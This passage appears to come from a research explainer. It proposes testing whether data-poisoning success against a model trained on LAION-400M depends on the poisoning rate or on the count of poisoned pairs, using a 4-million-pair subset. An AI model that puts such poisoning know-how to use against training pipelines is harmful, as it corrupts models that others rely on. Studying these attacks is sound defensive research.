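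Researchers could test the two rules without another run on the full corpus. They could take a random 4 million pairs from LAION-400M, give some target pictures 10 poisoned pairs and others 1,000, and train the same network in the same way. If success depends on the poisoning rate, attacks with 10 pairs should succeed about 60% of the time, as in the full corpus. If it depends on the count, attacks with 1,000 pairs should succeed that often, and those with 10 less often. Each run would take a hundredth of the computation, so the team could also train several models and see how much the results vary between runs.
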